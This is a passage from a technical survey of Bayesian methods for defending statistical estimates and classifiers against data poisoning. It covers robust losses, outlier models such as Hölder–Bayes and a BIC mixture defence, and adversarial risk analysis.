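Tempering is nearly useless against loud poison, though, because it doesn't move the center of the posterior. Marusic and colleagues show that in large samples, raising every record's likelihood to the same power changes only the posterior's spread. In the running example, with a flat prior, the tempered posterior is still centered on 0.60. Its 95% interval reaches the true value only if the defender counts the 100 scores as fewer than 11.

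Setting the tolerance can also require rerunning a slow sampling algorithm dozens of times, as Li, Nguyen and Lai (2026) note in *Robust Model Selection for Discovery of Latent Mechanistic Processes*. They found coarsening robust in many of their experiments, but it can fail in simple situations, and they point out that it has no formal guarantee of correctness.

### A weight for every record

Tempering treats a score of 6 and a score of 0 alike. Wang, Kucukelbir and Blei (2016), in *Robust Probabilistic Modeling with Bayesian Data Reweighting*, instead give each record its own power wᵢ, put a prior on these weights, and infer them together with θ:

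p(θ, w | data) ∝ p(θ) × p(w) × ∏ p(yᵢ | θ)^wᵢ

The prior on the weights favors values near 1. Lowering a record's weight therefore has a cost, which is worth paying only when the record is very unlikely under the model. With a Gamma prior, for example, the most probable weight at a given θ is

wᵢ = (a − 1) / (b − log p(yᵢ | θ))

where a and b are the parameters of the prior. As a record becomes less likely, its weight falls toward zero, and Wang and colleagues prove that its influence on the posterior mean does too. (In practice they prefer a Beta prior, which keeps every weight between 0 and 1.)

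One test of the method used simulated waiting times in a computer network. The waits averaged 5 in normal operation and 50 during failures, and failures produced 25% of the data. The ordinary posterior was narrow and centered on 18, while the reweighted posteriors came much closer to the normal average.

Reweighting is another way to get heavy tails. Marusic and colleagues show that averaging a normal likelihood over unknown Gamma-distributed weights gives a Cauchy-type likelihood. They also show that reweighting can bias the estimate even when no data is poisoned. Exponential data, for example, have one long tail, so reducing the weight of unlikely records mostly affects clean records in that tail, and the estimate converges to the wrong rate however much clean data arrives. An adjustment that goes back to Huber removes this kind of bias, but the defender has to calculate it from an assumed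 model of the clean data.

In another experiment, Marusic and colleagues used a million film ratings and replaced some users' data with random values. They measured prediction error by the negative log-likelihood on held-out ratings, where lower is better. With 10% corruption, the error was 1.758 for the standard model and 1.746 for the reweighted one. They attribute the small gain to the 1-to-5 rating scale, which prevents any corrupted rating from being extreme. Much of the data that a poisoner would want to corrupt is limited in the same way, including pixels, which have a maximum brightness, and spam labels, which have only two possible values.

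### Generalised posteriors and the density-power loss

Bissiri, Holmes and Walker (2013), in *A General Framework for Updating Belief Distributions*, provide a way to keep the model of the clean data and change only how records count. Their generalised posterior replaces the negative log-likelihood with another loss ℓ:

p(θ | data) ∝ p(θ) × exp(−β × Σ ℓ(yᵢ, θ))

The number β sets the weight of the data relative to the prior. If ℓ is the negative log-likelihood and β is 1, the update is Bayes' rule. As with Bayes' rule, processing the records one at a time or all at once gives the same result.

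The framework doesn't provide robustness by itself, because a defender who chooses squared error gets the fragile normal posterior back. Ghosh and colleagues similarly criticize a family of loss-based posteriors for giving every record, including outliers, equal weight.

A popular robust choice is the density-power loss. For a model with density f_θ and a constant γ > 0, it is

ℓ(y, θ) = −(1/γ) f_θ(y)^γ + (1/(1 + γ)) ∫ f_θ(x)^(1+γ) dx

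The first term lowers the loss when the model gives y a high density. Because f_θ(y)^γ cannot fall below zero, a record with very low density can add only a limited amount to the loss. With a logarithm, that amount would grow without limit as the density approached zero. The integral keeps a model from lowering its loss by concentrating density on a few records. As γ approaches 0, the loss approaches the negative log-likelihood, apart from a constant.

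For a normal model with known variance 1, the integral doesn't depend on θ and drops out. Setting the derivative of the remaining loss to zero gives

Σ wᵢ(yᵢ − θ) = 0, with wᵢ = exp(−γ(yᵢ − θ)²/2)

The estimate is a weighted mean whose weights depend on the estimate itself.

With γ = 0.5, a loud score at 6 has a weight of exp(−9), or about 0.0001, and all ten together move the estimate by only about 0.0002. Quiet poison at 1.5 moves the estimate by about 0.175, more than the 0.15 it moves the plain mean.

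The reason is that downweighting also weakens the clean scores that hold the estimate down, and it weakens them more than the poison. At θ = 0.175, each quiet score has a weight of 0.64, so the poison exerts 64% of the pull it would have in a plain mean. The clean scores that hold the estimate down are mostly low and lose weight as the estimate rises, so their combined pull is only 54% of what it would be in a plain mean.

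Adding sampling noise gives these typical errors (root mean square), with the plain mean and median repeated for comparison.

| Estimator | No attack | Quiet poison | Loud poison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain mean | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.61 |
| Median | 0.12 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| Density power, γ = 0.5 | 0.11 | 0.21 | 0.12 |

When the ten poisoned scores lie far from the clean ones, the density-power estimate is nearly as good as it would be without them, whereas the median still has a bias of 0.14.

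The robust estimate loses little precision on clean data. Ghosh and Basu (2015), in *Robust Bayes estimation using the density power divergence*, measure this loss by efficiency, the variance of the ordinary estimate divided by that of the robust estimate. Efficiency is 98.8% for γ = 0.1 and 94.1% for γ = 0.25, and their formula gives about 84% for γ = 0.5. The robust estimate also depends more on the prior, because it gives the data less weight. When they centered the prior on 6 although the true mean was 5, larger values of γ gave larger errors.

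Some Bayesians dislike generalised posteriors because they are not conditional probabilities under the original model. Ghosh and colleagues answer that the density-power posterior is an ordinary posterior under a suitably modified model and prior. The prior has to be proper, because the density-power loss for a normal mean stays below a fixed limit however far θ is from the data, so a flat prior would give a posterior with infinite total probability. A very wide normal prior works.

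The defender also has to choose β. Jewson, Smith and Holmes (2018), in *Principles of Bayesian Inference using General Divergence Criteria*, stress that analysts should be prepared to bet at the odds their posterior gives. With β = 1 and γ = 0.5, the formulas of Ghosh and Basu give a posterior standard deviation of 0.17 for 100 clean scores, but the estimate's typical error is 0.11. Raising β to about 2.4 would lower the standard deviation to match.

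### What bounded influence guarantees

Statisticians check whether a posterior resists outliers with the posterior influence function. Let F be the dataset treated as a distribution, with probability 1/n on each record, and let δ_y be the distribution that always produces y. The function is

PIF(y; θ) = d/dε p(θ | (1 − ε)F + εδ_y), evaluated at ε = 0

The influence function is the rate at which the posterior density at θ changes when a tiny share of the data moves to the value y. The posterior has bounded influence if this rate stays below some fixed limit for all y and θ. For the ordinary normal posterior, the rate grows in proportion to the distance of y from the center, so it has no limit. Ghosh and Basu calculated a closely related function for density-power posteriors and found it bounded for every positive γ they tried.

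Marusic and colleagues give a general theory of how the loss, the prior and the utility function each affect the robustness of M-posteriors. These are generalised posteriors built from the losses that robust statisticians use for point estimates.

A record's influence on the posterior depends mostly on the loss. The derivative of the loss with respect to θ, called the score, measures how strongly the record shifts the estimate of θ. If the score is bounded, the posterior influence function is also bounded under mild conditions on the prior. If the loss is convex and its score grows without limit as y becomes extreme, the influence is unbounded.

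The prior matters when contamination is heavy. Marusic and colleagues define the breakdown point of a posterior as the smallest share of records an adversary must corrupt to move the posterior arbitrarily far. This share is one record in n for the ordinary normal posterior, but it depends on the tails of the prior for symmetric convex losses with a bounded score.

- With a flat prior, the breakdown point is one half.
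- With a prior whose tails fall off exponentially, it is at least one half and approaches one half as n grows.
- With a prior whose tails are lighter than that, such as a normal prior, it doesn't exist. Even corrupting every record cannot move the posterior arbitrarily far.

The utility function determines which summary of the posterior the defender reports, but this choice makes little difference to robustness. Marusic and colleagues show that posterior means and quantiles both take their robustness from the posterior. In the running example, the ordinary posterior is symmetric around the plain mean, so under loud poison its median is also 0.60. Huber recommended reporting a few quantiles in preference to means and variances. This is good advice for ordinary samples, since the median is much more robust than the mean, but reporting quantiles of a fragile posterior does not make the result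 robust.

Posteriors built from bounded losses never break down. Marusic and colleagues regard this as a defect, because nothing in such a posterior would reveal a catastrophic failure. The density-power loss for a normal mean is one of these bounded losses. If 60 of the 100 scores were poison at 6, the density-power posterior would settle near 6, which isn't arbitrarily far from the truth but is still useless to the defender.

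### Many moderate records

The influence function describes what happens as ε approaches zero. Fujisawa and colleagues call this robustness "inherently infinitesimal", and their method, Hölder–Bayes, infers ε along with θ. A poisoner who controls 10% of the data is far from that limit, and the damage can grow faster than the contamination. Ghosh and Basu simulated 20 scores with a true mean of 5 and replaced some of them with 8. With γ = 0.5, the bias was 0.03 at 5% contamination, 0.08 at 10% and 0.24 at 20%. These biases are still much smaller than those of the ordinary posterior, which had a bias of 0.61 at 20%.

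Nakagawa and Hashimoto, in *Comparison of two robust Bayes estimations using the divergence under heavy contamination*, likewise report that density-power estimates become more biased as the share of outliers grows. They discuss a related loss, the γ-divergence, that can tolerate a large share of outliers under an assumption about their distribution. But for a normal mean with known variance, the two losses have their minimum at the same θ, so quiet poison also moves the γ-divergence estimate to 0.175.

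An attacker who knows the defender's loss can place poison at the distance from the estimate where a record has the most influence. For the density-power loss, this distance is 1/√γ, or 1.4 when γ = 0.5. With 10% contamination, the most damaging position is about 1.6, so quiet poison at 1.5 was close to the worst case. The table gives the largest shift an attacker can cause by adding poison, ignoring sampling noise.

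| Contamination fraction ε | Median | Density power, γ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.18 |
| 0.20 | 0.32 | 0.40 |
| 0.30 | 0.57 | 0.74 |

The density-power estimate has a worst case about 25 to 30% larger than the median's. Tuning wouldn't remove this gap, since γ = 0.5 already minimizes the largest influence a single record can have. The gap is tolerable when estimating a single average, and in exchange the estimate almost ignores poisoned records that stand out.

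The method can fail badly when records have many dimensions. In the earlier example of 10,000 records with 100 scores each, 1,000 are poisoned, with every score close to 1. With γ = 0.5, the average weight of a clean record at the true center is about 1.6 × 10⁻⁹, because even a typical clean record lies at a distance of 10. The 9,000 clean records have a total weight of about 0.00001. If the estimate moves to the poisoned cluster, each poisoned record has a weight near 1, so the density-power loss is lowest there. The error at that point is 10, compared with 1.0 for the plain mean and about 0.1 for the spectral filter. Reducing γ to 0.01 avoids this failure, but the error is then about 1.1, slightly worse than the plain mean.

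The spectral filter succeeds because it detects records that push in the same direction. Limiting each record's influence does not address coordination, so 1,000 moderate pushes can add up to a large one. The limit also applies only to records that are present, so it does not stop an attacker from deleting honest ones.

More data worsens the problem by narrowing the posterior around the wrong value. Suppose the defender has 10,000 single scores, 10% of them quiet poison. The density-power posterior is centered on 0.175 with a standard deviation of about 0.02, so the true value is nearly ten standard deviations away. The error is small, but the defender cannot detect it from the posterior. Coarsening would at least keep the posterior wide.

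Supporters of these methods can reply that worst-case methods also fail to remove quiet poison, and that no estimator can guarantee an error below 0.14 in the 100-score example. Bounding influence forces an attacker to give up the most damaging records, and the defender doesn't have to guess who the attacker is, what they want or how many records they control. It also protects against typing errors and broken sensors. The loss of accuracy on clean data is often small, and sometimes accuracy improves. On the film ratings with no added corruption, the reweighted model's prediction error was 1.690, against 1.724 for the standard model. Marusic and colleagues take this as a sign that the original ratings were already mildly contaminated.

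This is a good reply for accidents and crude attacks, but it is weaker against the attackers Rios Insua and colleagues consider, who adapt to the defense and have a specific goal. A low weight means only that a record disagrees with the model. Wang and colleagues used their method to identify people with unusual taste in films, and a spam filter might discount legitimate but unusual mail in the same way. That would help an attacker who wants the filter to mishandle such mail.

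## Inferring which records are poisoned, and how many

A low weight shows that a record fits the model badly, but a defender may also want to know whether there is an attack, how large it is, and which records to check first. Bayesian statisticians can treat the answers as further unknowns in the model and infer them together with θ. This requires the defender to assume something about what poison looks like.

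In *Robustness in the Strategy of Scientific Model Building*, Box (1979) defended this approach against the robust statistics of the time. He argued that statisticians should keep the classical methods and put outliers into the model, where the assumptions are explicit, rather than keep inventing special estimators.

### A hidden label for every record

Box and George Tiao had published such a model in 1968. Each record has a hidden label marking it as ordinary or an outlier. With probability 1 − ε the record is an ordinary draw from Normal(θ, σ²), and with probability ε it is an outlier, drawn from a normal distribution with the same center but a larger variance. In a later version, each outlier's center instead shifts by its own unknown amount. The posterior was hard to compute because 100 records have 2¹⁰⁰ possible combinations of labels.

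Verdinelli and Wasserman (1991), in *Bayesian analysis of outlier problems using the Gibbs sampler*, got around this by drawing one group of unknowns at a time, given the current values of the rest. They used the version with shifts and also made ε itself unknown, which they believed nobody had done before. Its prior is a Beta(a, b) distribution, which covers the numbers between 0 and 1 and has mean a/(a + b). Their sampler starts from arbitrary values and repeats five steps:

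1. Correct the records currently labeled as outliers by subtracting their shifts, and draw θ from its posterior given the corrected data.
2. Draw σ² from its posterior given the same corrected data.
3. Compute each record's probability of being an outlier under the current values, and draw its label with that probability.
4. Draw a new shift for every record, using the record itself if its label is "outlier" and only the prior if it isn't.
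5. Count the outlier labels, k, and draw ε from Beta(a + k, b + n − k).

After enough rounds, the draws behave like draws from the joint posterior. The share of draws in which a record is labeled an outlier approximates the posterior probability that it is poisoned.

Step 3 is Bayes' rule for a single record. If p is the clean density and q is the density of outliers, averaged over the possible shifts, then

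P(poison | y) = εq(y) / [εq(y) + (1 − ε)p(y)]

In the 100-score example, suppose that ε is 0.1, clean scores are Normal(0, 1) and outliers are Normal(0, 10²).

| Score | Clean density | Outlier density | Probability of poison |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.399 | 0.040 | 0.01 |
| 1.5 | 0.130 | 0.039 | 0.03 |
| 3 | 0.004 | 0.038 | 0.49 |
| 6 | 0.000000006 | 0.033 | 0.999998 |

The model identifies conspicuous poisoned records with near certainty. It assigns an inconspicuous record at 1.5 a 0.03 probability of being poisoned, which is lower than the prior probability of 0.10.

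Quiet poison also distorts the estimate of ε. Verdinelli and Wasserman used a Beta(0.18, 3.5) prior, which has a mean of 0.05 and puts 99% of its probability below one half. With this prior, and θ held at its true value, the posterior mean of ε is between 0.12 and 0.13 under loud poison. That is slightly too high, because the wide outlier model implies that a few more outliers lie among the clean scores. Under quiet poison, the posterior mean is about 0.002, because the model places most outliers more than 3 from the center and the data contain none there. The estimate of θ is then nearly the plain mean, 0.15.

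Verdinelli and Wasserman tried the model on Charles Darwin's data on height differences within 15 pairs of cross-fertilized and self-fertilized plants. Two of the differences, −67 and −48, look suspiciously low. With ε fixed at 0.05, their probabilities of being outliers were almost 0.40 and slightly over 0.20, and the probability that the data contained no outliers was 0.435. When ε was unknown, the probability of no outliers rose to 0.670, but the posterior for the average difference hardly changed. A defender who mainly wants a good estimate of θ can therefore tolerate a lot of doubt about whether individual records are outliers.

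This stability depends on the outliers being visible in the data. Verdinelli and Wasserman also considered yes-or-no records, some of which have been flipped. Of 104 students asked whether they had beaten someone up, 21 said yes. If p is the true share and ε the probability of a flip, the expected share of yes answers is p(1 − ε) + (1 − p)ε. A fifth of the answers could be yes because p is 0.20 and no answers were flipped, or because p is 0 and a fifth of the answers were flipped. More data of this kind can't distinguish between these explanations, so the conclusion depends on the prior. With the priors they used, a "yes" had a 0.35 probability of being a flipped answer and a "no" had a 0.01 probability. Spam labels are also binary, so a defender can't detect flips from the labels alone and has to compare them with the messages.

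### Poison that fits another class better

*A BIC-based Mixture Model Defense against Data Poisoning Attacks on Classifiers* (Li, Miller and colleagues, 2022) makes this comparison without specifying an outlier distribution. The attacker inserts genuine examples of one class under the label of another, such as legitimate emails labeled as spam, to lower overall accuracy. The attacker can poison any number of classes but doesn't know about the defense. The defender has no verified clean data and doesn't know whether there is an attack or which classes it affects.

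The defense describes each class as a mixture of clusters and judges changes to the clusters by the Bayesian information criterion:

BIC = (number of parameters) × ½ log n − log-likelihood

Lower values are better. In large samples, BIC approximates the negative log-probability of the data under a model after averaging over the model's parameters, so comparing BIC values is a rough form of Bayesian model comparison. The algorithm works as follows:

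1. Fit a mixture to each class, using BIC to choose the number of clusters.
2. For every cluster, work out how much BIC would fall if the cluster were removed and its examples reassigned to the clusters that explain them best, in any class.
3. Work out the same for revising the cluster, which means moving out only the examples that another class explains better and refitting the cluster to the rest.
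4. Make the one change that lowers BIC most, and repeat until no change lowers it.
5. Delete every example that has ended up in a class other than the one on its label.

Moving a mislabeled email to the class it resembles raises the likelihood, and removing a cluster of such emails reduces the number of parameters, so both terms of BIC improve when the poison is found. The table shows results for the most damaging attack on each dataset.

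| Dataset and classifier | Accuracy, no attack | Accuracy, attack | Accuracy, attack and defense | Poison removed | Clean data removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TREC05 emails, linear | 95% | 71% | 87% | 81% | 11% |
| Newsgroup posts, linear | 92% | 53% | 87% | 78% | 2% |
| MNIST digits, linear | 96% | 57% | 94% | 93% | 5% |
| CIFAR10 photographs, neural network | about 86% | 74% | 84% | 93% | 16% |
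| STL10 photographs, neural network | 90% | 82% | 89% | 80% | 0.3% |

These recoveries are large given how little the defender knows at the start. Li and colleagues also ran SEVER, the gradient-based filter, and gave it the true share of poisoned examples, but it brought the same linear classifier to only 66% on the newsgroup posts. A simpler defense that relabels each example to match its ten nearest neighbors did slightly better than the BIC method on MNIST but much worse on the photographs.

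An earlier version of the BIC defense assumed that the defender knew which of two classes was clean. Li and colleagues tested it without that knowledge by applying it to each class in turn. When they poisoned the spam class with 6,000 legitimate emails, the defense removed 39% of the clean data and only 11% of the poison. Accuracy fell to 57%, compared with 75% with no defense and 93% with the newer version.

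The newer version deleted 789 emails even when there was no attack, so a deletion is not evidence of an attack. These emails fitted both classes about equally well, and deleting them slightly raised accuracy on the test set, but deleting them may still matter to the people who send such emails.

The experiments favor the method because every poisoned example was a typical member of some other class. An attacker who knew about the defense could choose examples that fit their false labels well enough that the algorithm would not move them.

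### Hölder–Bayes

Hölder–Bayes, a method from Fujisawa and colleagues, models only the clean data, not the poison. A clean density p_θ has a total probability of 1, but the clean source supplies only 1 − ε of the data, so the method fits the scaled model (1 − ε)p_θ and leaves the rest of the data unexplained. An ordinary likelihood can't be used for this because it would have to give some density to every record, including the unexplained ones.

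They use a loss from a family called Hölder divergences. The default choice is the density-power loss applied to the scaled model. Two quantities matter:

- S(θ) is the average of p_θ(yᵢ)^γ over the actual records.
- C(θ) = ∫ p_θ(x)^(1+γ) dx is the value that this average would have, in expectation, if every record came from p_θ.

The loss is

H(θ, ε) = γ(1 − ε)^(1+γ) C(θ) − (1 + γ)(1 − ε)^γ S(θ)

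and the joint posterior is

p(θ, ε | data) ∝ p(θ, ε) × exp(−βn H(θ, ε))

For a given θ, setting the derivative of H with respect to ε to zero gives

ε* = 1 − S/C

Records far out in the tails of p_θ add almost nothing to S. If a tenth of the records lie there, S is about 90% of C, so ε* is about 0.10. The full method keeps a posterior over ε instead of using this single estimate. The related γ-divergence can't be used to estimate ε, because its loss doesn't change when the model is multiplied by 1 − ε.

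The estimate goes wrong when poison lies where the model expects clean data. Let ρ be the average of p_θ(x)^γ over the poison distribution Q. Fujisawa and colleagues call this the tail overlap. In a large sample with θ at its true value,

S = (1 − ε)C + ερ

and substituting this into the formula for ε* gives

ε* = 1 − (1 − ε) − ερ/C = ε(1 − ρ/C)

The estimate is therefore too low by ερ/C. For a standard normal model and poison at a single point y, ρ/C equals √(1 + γ) × exp(−γy²/2). With γ = 0.5 and a true ε of 0.10, this gives

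- 0.0002 for loud poison at 6, so ε* is 0.10
- 0.70 for quiet poison at 1.5, so ε* is 0.03
- 1 for poison at 0.9, so ε* is 0.

If the poison is closer to the center than 0.9, the formula gives a negative number, and the best permitted value of ε is zero. Sampling noise makes poison near the center even harder to notice. With 100 scores, ε* has a standard error of about 0.02, so an estimate of 0.03 is hard to distinguish from no attack. With 10,000 scores, the defender could be confident that something was wrong but would still estimate ε at 0.03.

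Inferring ε doesn't improve the estimate of θ in this example, because C doesn't depend on θ. Whatever ε is, the best θ is still the density-power estimate, which is 0.175 under quiet poison.

For each posterior draw of θ and ε, Hölder–Bayes rounds nε to a whole number K and flags the K records with the lowest density under that θ. A record's frequency of detection is the share of draws that flag it. Fujisawa and colleagues stress that this is not the probability that the record is poison, because the model contains no hidden labels. Under quiet poison, K would typically be about 3. Around 17 honest scores lie further from the fitted center than the poison does, so the method would flag honest records.

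### What the theorems cover

Fujisawa and colleagues study contamination that doesn't shrink as data accumulate. They prove that the posterior influence function is bounded, which limits the marginal effect of any single record. They also prove that the posterior's average loss exceeds the smallest achievable loss by an amount of order 1/√n. As n grows, the posterior approaches a normal distribution centered on the values of θ and ε that minimize the loss.

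These three results don't require small tail overlap, but they also don't guarantee that the minimizing values are the true ones. Another theorem shows that if the loss curves upward strongly enough near its minimum, the squared distance between the minimizing pair and the true pair is at most a constant times ερ. The last theorem similarly limits how much contamination distorts the posterior's spread. The guarantee is strong for loud poison, even if ε is large, because ρ is tiny. With quiet poison the limit is loose, and the other theorems imply that more data will concentrate the posterior around the wrong pair.

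The bounded influence also assumes a fixed β. By default, Fujisawa and colleagues compute β from the data by raising the sample variance (or the determinant of the covariance matrix, if records contain several numbers) to the power γ/2. Because the sample variance is not robust, one score of 600 among 99 clean ones in the 100-score example would raise β from about 1 to 7.7 and make the posterior almost three times as narrow, though its center would barely move. Fujisawa and colleagues note that a defender could use a robust measure of spread instead, which seems safer against an attacker.

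### How well it counts

In simulations with 1,000 records, Hölder–Bayes estimated ε accurately. Some simulations added a second cluster centered at (5, 5) to clean data centered at (0, 0), and others raised some regression responses by 6 standard deviations of the noise. In the regression, when the true ε was 0.40, the estimate averaged 0.399. The prediction error stayed near its minimum of 1, compared with 2.60 for the ordinary posterior and 2.32 for a heavy-tailed likelihood.

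The estimated number of outliers can be very uncertain. For one dataset with a cluster of about 20% of the records, the estimate was 207, with a 95% interval from 94 to 314. On clean data, the average estimates of ε were 0.06 and 0.035 in the two settings, because ε can't be negative and any uncertainty about it pulls the posterior mean above zero. A small positive estimate is therefore weak evidence of an attack.

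Fujisawa and colleagues then used three public regression datasets, one on California house prices and two on robot arms. They raised a random 20% of the training responses by about 6 standard deviations. The table gives the average estimate of ε for three values of γ, with the estimate for the original data in brackets.

| Dataset | γ = 0.1 | γ = 0.5 | γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| House prices | 0.02 (0.02) | 0.24 (0.05) | 0.28 (0.10) |
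| Robot arm, kin8nm | 0.03 (0.03) | 0.21 (0.02) | 0.22 (0.03) |
| Robot arm, pumadyn-32fh | 0.03 (0.03) | 0.21 (0.02) | 0.32 (0.14) |

With γ = 0.5, the estimates are close to the truth on both robot-arm datasets. With γ = 0.1, they are the same whether or not a fifth of the data is poisoned, probably because the loss is then close to the ordinary likelihood, so the fitted noise level grows until the poisoned points no longer look extreme. With γ = 1, the method estimates 14% contamination in the original pumadyn-32fh data. Fujisawa and colleagues have no automatic way to choose γ, and a defender who doesn't know ε can't easily tell which estimate to believe.

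They also warn that on real data ε measures how much of the data doesn't fit the model, for whatever reason. House prices don't follow a straight line with normal errors, so some honest records count as contamination. A defender therefore can't tell from the estimate alone whether there has been an attack.

### Deleting records or keeping the doubt

Many defenders would use these probabilities to clean the dataset, deleting every record above some threshold and training on the rest as if it were clean. The cleaned data work with any training method, but this approach discards the uncertainty. In the hidden-label model above, a record with a score of 3.0 has a 0.49 probability of being poison, and one with a score of 3.1 has a 0.56 probability. A threshold of 0.5 keeps the first record at full weight and deletes the second.

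An attacker can exploit this by placing all ten poisoned scores at 3.0. The threshold doesn't remove them, and they move the mean to 0.30. If the defender keeps the full mixture model with ε at 0.1, each poisoned score gets about two thirds the weight of an honest one, and the estimate is about 0.22. In Darwin's data, no record's probability of being an outlier reaches 0.5, so the threshold would delete nothing and the result would be the same as in the ordinary analysis, where the posterior for the average difference peaks at 20.9. Averaging over the labels moves the posterior upward, because the two low values might be outliers.

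Keeping the probabilities also lets the defender account for how bad each kind of mistake is. If keeping a poisoned record is nine times as bad as deleting an honest one, the defender minimizes expected loss by deleting every record whose probability of being poisoned is above 0.10. If the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 0.50. The defender can't use the frequency of detection in this calculation, because it isn't the probability that a record is poisoned. But the posterior for ε gives the defender a range for how many records to delete. On kin8nm, deleting the number at the low end of the range removed 88% of the injected records and no honest ones. Deleting the number at the high end removed 99.9% of the injected records, but 14% of the deleted records were honest.

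Keeping uncertainty about which records are poisoned, rather than deleting the suspected ones, has only a small practical benefit when the poison is easy to see. On kin8nm, Hölder–Bayes cut the prediction error from 0.384 to 0.206. Deleting the estimated number of records and refitting the ordinary model gave 0.204, the same as a refit that used the true labels to choose the deletions. On the house-price data, Hölder–Bayes did slightly better than deletion, 0.97 against 1.00, but both results varied widely between random splits of the data. Keeping the uncertainty helps mainly with borderline records, and these experiments contained few.

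### Outliers that somebody chose

Most of these models were built for accidental data contamination rather than attacks. Verdinelli and Wasserman's examples use data on plants, survey answers and space shuttle launches. Fujisawa and colleagues injected their outliers at random and far from the clean data. Li and colleagues designed their defense for attacks, but assumed that the attacker did not know about it.

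It is reasonable to expect accidental errors in the tails, because nothing makes a broken sensor's readings look normal. An attacker can choose where to put the poison, and the best place depends on the defense. The next table gives the values of θ and ε that minimize the Hölder–Bayes loss with γ = 0.5 in the running example, with ten poisoned scores at different positions and sampling noise ignored. The true values are θ = 0 and ε = 0.10.

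| Position of the poison | Estimate of θ | Estimate of ε |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.14 | 0.00 |
| 1.5 | 0.18 | 0.03 |
| 2 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| 3 | 0.07 | 0.09 |
| 6 | 0.00 | 0.10 |

The estimate of ε is accurate when the poison does almost no harm, but it is less than a third of the true value when the poison does the most harm. The harm and the underestimate both come from the tail overlap, because poisoned records keep much of their weight only if they lie near the clean data, where they look clean. Moving the poison from 3 to 1.5 more than doubles the damage and makes the attack look smaller, so an attacker doesn't have to trade damage against detection here.

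Copying or deleting honest records also defeats hidden labels, because it leaves no false record to label.

Luo and Gao's work on confidence intervals implies that any method for estimating ε must assume something about the poison. The hidden-label model assumes a density for outliers, the BIC defense assumes that poison fits another class better, and Hölder–Bayes assumes that poison lies in the tails. If an attacker chose the contamination, the defender might make a better assumption by predicting the attacker's choice. For example, a defender who expected poison near 1.5 could replace the wide outlier distribution with Normal(1.5, 0.1²). This would raise the probability that a score of 1.5 is poisoned from 0.03 to 0.77, but honest scores of 1.5 would get the same probability. If the poison were at 6 instead, the model would label all ten poisoned scores as clean.

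## Modelling the poisoner's choice with adversarial risk analysis

Adversarial risk analysis (ARA) is a method for predicting what an attacker will do. The defender assigns a probability to each possible type of attacker, defined by its goals, beliefs and abilities, and works out which attack each type would choose. This gives a probability for every attack, and the defender makes the decision with the highest expected utility under those probabilities. *Computational adversarial risk analysis for general security games* (Camacho, Naveiro and Rios Insua, 2025) traces the method to 2009 and lists applications to piracy, roadside bombs, counter-terrorism and cybersecurity. ARA's application to data poisoning is much less advanced.

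### The case for a forecast

Most game-theoretic models of security assume common knowledge, meaning that each side knows the other's payoffs and beliefs, and knows that the other side knows its own. Supporters of adversarial risk analysis (ARA), such as Rios Insua and colleagues, consider this unrealistic in security because attackers conceal information, including their aims. For example, a defender can't ask a spammer how much a delivered email is worth to them.

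Banks, Gallego and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Risk Analysis (Overview)*, object that game theory assumes the opponent will do the most damaging thing possible. They argue that this assumption leads to expensive protection, while real opponents are often less ruthless and less calculating. The criticism fits minimax defenses better than game theory in general, where attackers maximize their own payoff and this need not mean maximizing the defender's loss. For example, the spammers who misreported mail to Gmail wanted their own messages delivered, and many attacks that would have ruined the filter would have earned them nothing.

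Another complaint is that equilibrium solutions can be fragile. They usually depend on a single estimate of the attacker's payoffs, and Banks and colleagues cite work in which small errors in that estimate changed the solution. A game can also have several equilibria, with no clear way to choose among them. Banks and colleagues don't consider any of these objections decisive, and they acknowledge that game theorists have worked hard to answer them.

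Adversarial risk analysis (ARA) divides a defender's uncertainty into three parts and puts probabilities on all of them. Aleatory uncertainty concerns the outcome once both sides have acted, such as which clean records happen to be collected. Epistemic uncertainty concerns the attacker's utilities, beliefs and resources. Concept uncertainty concerns how the attacker makes decisions. For example, one poisoner may calculate carefully, while another copies a published attack without adapting it.

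Banks and colleagues argue that a Bayesian defender who doesn't know the attacker's aims should still be comfortable putting probabilities on them, using past attacks and expert opinion. But they admit that the probability of each attack is the hardest quantity to obtain, and that every version of the method takes significant effort.

### Stackelberg, Nash and Bayes–Nash solutions

Game-theoretic methods for solving a contest between a defender and an attacker differ mainly in what each side sees before acting and what it must know about the other.

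| Solution | What the attacker sees first | What the solution requires |
|---|---|---|
| Stackelberg | The defender's choice | The defender knows the attacker's payoffs and beliefs |
| Nash | Nothing | Each side knows the other's payoffs and beliefs |
| Bayes–Nash | Only their own type | Both sides agree on the odds of each type |
| ARA | Depends on the problem | The defender has probabilities for the attacker's payoffs and beliefs |

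In a Stackelberg game, the defender moves first. The defender works out the attacker's best response to each possible defense, then picks the defense that does best against the response it provokes. In a Nash equilibrium, neither side can gain by changing its own choice alone. Rios Insua and colleagues match Stackelberg games to white-box attacks and Nash equilibria to black-box attacks, where both sides act without seeing what the other has done.

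A Bayes–Nash equilibrium allows for private information. Each side has a type that the other cannot see, and the solution gives the best action for every type. Unlike adversarial risk analysis (ARA), it requires a common prior, so the attacker has to know the odds that the defender assigns to each attacker type, and the defender has to know that the attacker knows them. ARA analyses the problem from the defender's side and uses only the defender's beliefs.

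A simple version of the 100-score example shows the differences most clearly. Suppose the defender subtracts a correction from the plain mean, and an attacker can use quiet poison to raise or lower that mean by 0.15.

- If both sides know that the attacker wants a high estimate, the Stackelberg and Nash solutions agree. The attacker raises the scores and the defender subtracts 0.15.
- If both sides know that the attacker is a vandal who wants the largest possible error, any correction gives the vandal a reason to push the other way. The best correction is zero in both solutions. In the Nash equilibrium, the vandal raises or lowers the scores with equal probability.
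- If there is a 90% chance of an attacker who wants a high estimate and otherwise no attacker, and both sides know these odds, the Bayes–Nash solution is to subtract 0.135.
- Under ARA, a defender who believes in the same odds also subtracts 0.135, whatever the attacker believes about the defender.

ARA and Bayes–Nash agree in the last two cases because an attacker who wants a high estimate will raise the scores whatever the defender does. The vandal's best attack, however, depends on the correction the vandal expects. A vandal who expects the plain mean can do equal damage by raising or lowering the scores, while one who expects the defender to subtract 0.135 will lower them. To forecast the attack, the defender must therefore estimate what the vandal expects, which may depend in turn on what the vandal thinks the defender expects.

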